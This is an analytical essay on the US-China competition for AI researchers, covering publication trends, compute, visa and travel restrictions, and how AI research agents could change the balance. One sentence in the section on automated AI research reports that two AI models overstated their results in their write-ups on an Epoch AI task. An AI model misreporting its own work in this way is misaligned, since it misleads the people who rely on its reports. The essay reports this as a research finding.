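Most of these studies find researchers through their published work, and the leading American labs publish less than they used to. Companies alone produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 and six of the 100 from 2024, according to Stanford HAI, although they released a growing share of the notable models. An engineer who moves from a university to OpenAI or Anthropic may publish nothing for years and so be missing from new samples of conference authors.

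American labs publish less than they used to, which makes the American decline in rankings of top papers look worse than it is. American institutions contributed to 58 of the top 100 publications from 2022 and 46 of those from 2024. The number of company papers in the top 100 fell by 13 over the same period. Some of those companies were Chinese, but American labs publishing less could still explain much of the American decline. China's own rise, from 34 to 41, is harder to discount. Hong Kong, which Stanford HAI counts separately, contributed to 15, some of them possibly shared with the mainland.

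Chinese labs that release open-weight models usually publish technical reports with long lists of names, so researchers can study DeepSeek's staff in detail. Nobody outside Anthropic could do the same for the people behind Claude. The Carnegie study partly avoids this gap in the data by following the same individuals after 2019, whether or not they kept publishing.

### What draws them, and what keeps them in

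American labs have more money to spend on researchers and much more compute for them to use. The United States has about seven times China's compute, and it had 1.5 times as many leading researchers in the 2022 conference sample. On those figures, each leading American researcher could have almost five times as much compute as a Chinese one. That overstates the difference in daily work, since both countries use many of their chips to serve customers. The gap is still a strong reason for researchers who want to test ideas on large models to choose California.

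American suspicion of Chinese researchers gives them a reason to leave or not to come. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 percent of Chinese university researchers in the United States felt that the government had racially profiled them. Chinese engineers also described customs officers searching their devices or those of people they knew. Prosecutors charged several researchers in well-publicized cases, many of which later collapsed. Most of the 100 people in the Carnegie sample stayed anyway, but they had already built careers in America. Students in China who are choosing a doctoral program have much less to lose by staying home.

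Beijing has recently started restricting the travel of AI staff to keep them in China. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) reported that some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now need official approval to go abroad. China had long restricted people in state companies and sensitive research. In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also need approval, even for short trips. These rules don't ban all travel, and it isn't clear how many families they cover.

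A broader regulation that took effect on September 15 lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on technology exports in a way that could endanger China's industrial or technological security. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, who warns that officials can define such offenses vaguely and change the definitions easily.

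Travel limits could protect trade secrets and would make it harder for American labs to recruit DeepSeek's best people. They may also discourage the people China most wants back from returning. A Chinese researcher at Google who is thinking of starting a company in Beijing must now consider that, if it succeeds, the whole family may need permission to visit California. Staff who can't travel freely also miss conferences, where researchers hear about unpublished work and meet possible colleagues. No study has yet measured either effect, because the limits are only months old.

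### How long the American lead in people could last

Those who think China is gaining in talent point mostly to new researchers, while those who favor the United States point mostly to researchers already there. In six years, 13 of the 100 people in the Carnegie sample left American institutions. If that rate continued and nobody replaced them, about 79 would remain after ten years, before counting retirements. So even if no more Chinese researchers came, the United States would take a long time to lose the ones it has.

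This favors the United States if the race is decided in the next few years. Over ten or fifteen years, the missing students would matter more. Students who would have started an American doctorate in 2026 would have finished in the early 2030s and been leading teams some years later. China would have them instead, along with a growing number who were never likely to leave. American universities could replace some of the missing students with students from India or Europe, but their Indian graduate enrollment fell by 34 percent in 2025–26.

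### When AI does the research

These comparisons assume that people will keep doing most of the research. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may avoid the ones they expect to fail, so the 46 percent figure may overstate the share of all such work that agents can do.

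Inventing something new is much harder for AI models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to find a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but had already seen the method, and still did not fully solve the task.

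Today's agents therefore replace hours of routine work more than they replace the best researchers. This weakens China's advantage first, because its greatest strength is its large supply of capable engineers. A simple economic formula for estimating how much this could matter treats research output as *L^a × C^(1−a)*, where *L* is the number of researchers, *C* is compute, and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on people. Agents that can do researchers' work lower *a*, because adding chips then does some of what adding people used to do. An assumption generous to China would give it twice as many researchers as the United States and a seventh of the compute.

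| Weight on researchers (*a*) | American research output, as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 0.74 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 |

China leads only if people get at least about three-quarters of the weight. Nobody knows the value of *a*, and the formula ignores differences in skill. It also assumes that extra people can always make up for missing chips. If researchers need a minimum amount of compute to test an idea, China is worse off than the table suggests.

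If a good researcher can direct hundreds of agents, the compute that comes with a job would also become a larger part of its appeal, which would help American labs recruit. The United States would need fewer foreign researchers overall, but visa rules would do more harm if they made it lose one of the few who can think of a new method.

China could still benefit from research agents without matching the United States in compute. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so Chinese labs can soon run agents nearly as good as those American labs sell, though fewer of them. These agents could help improve the unstable software for Huawei's chips. That work suits agents better than the search for new training methods because programmers can test the code automatically. But American labs may keep their strongest research agents to themselves, which would make the gap between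 the two countries' agents larger than public releases suggest.
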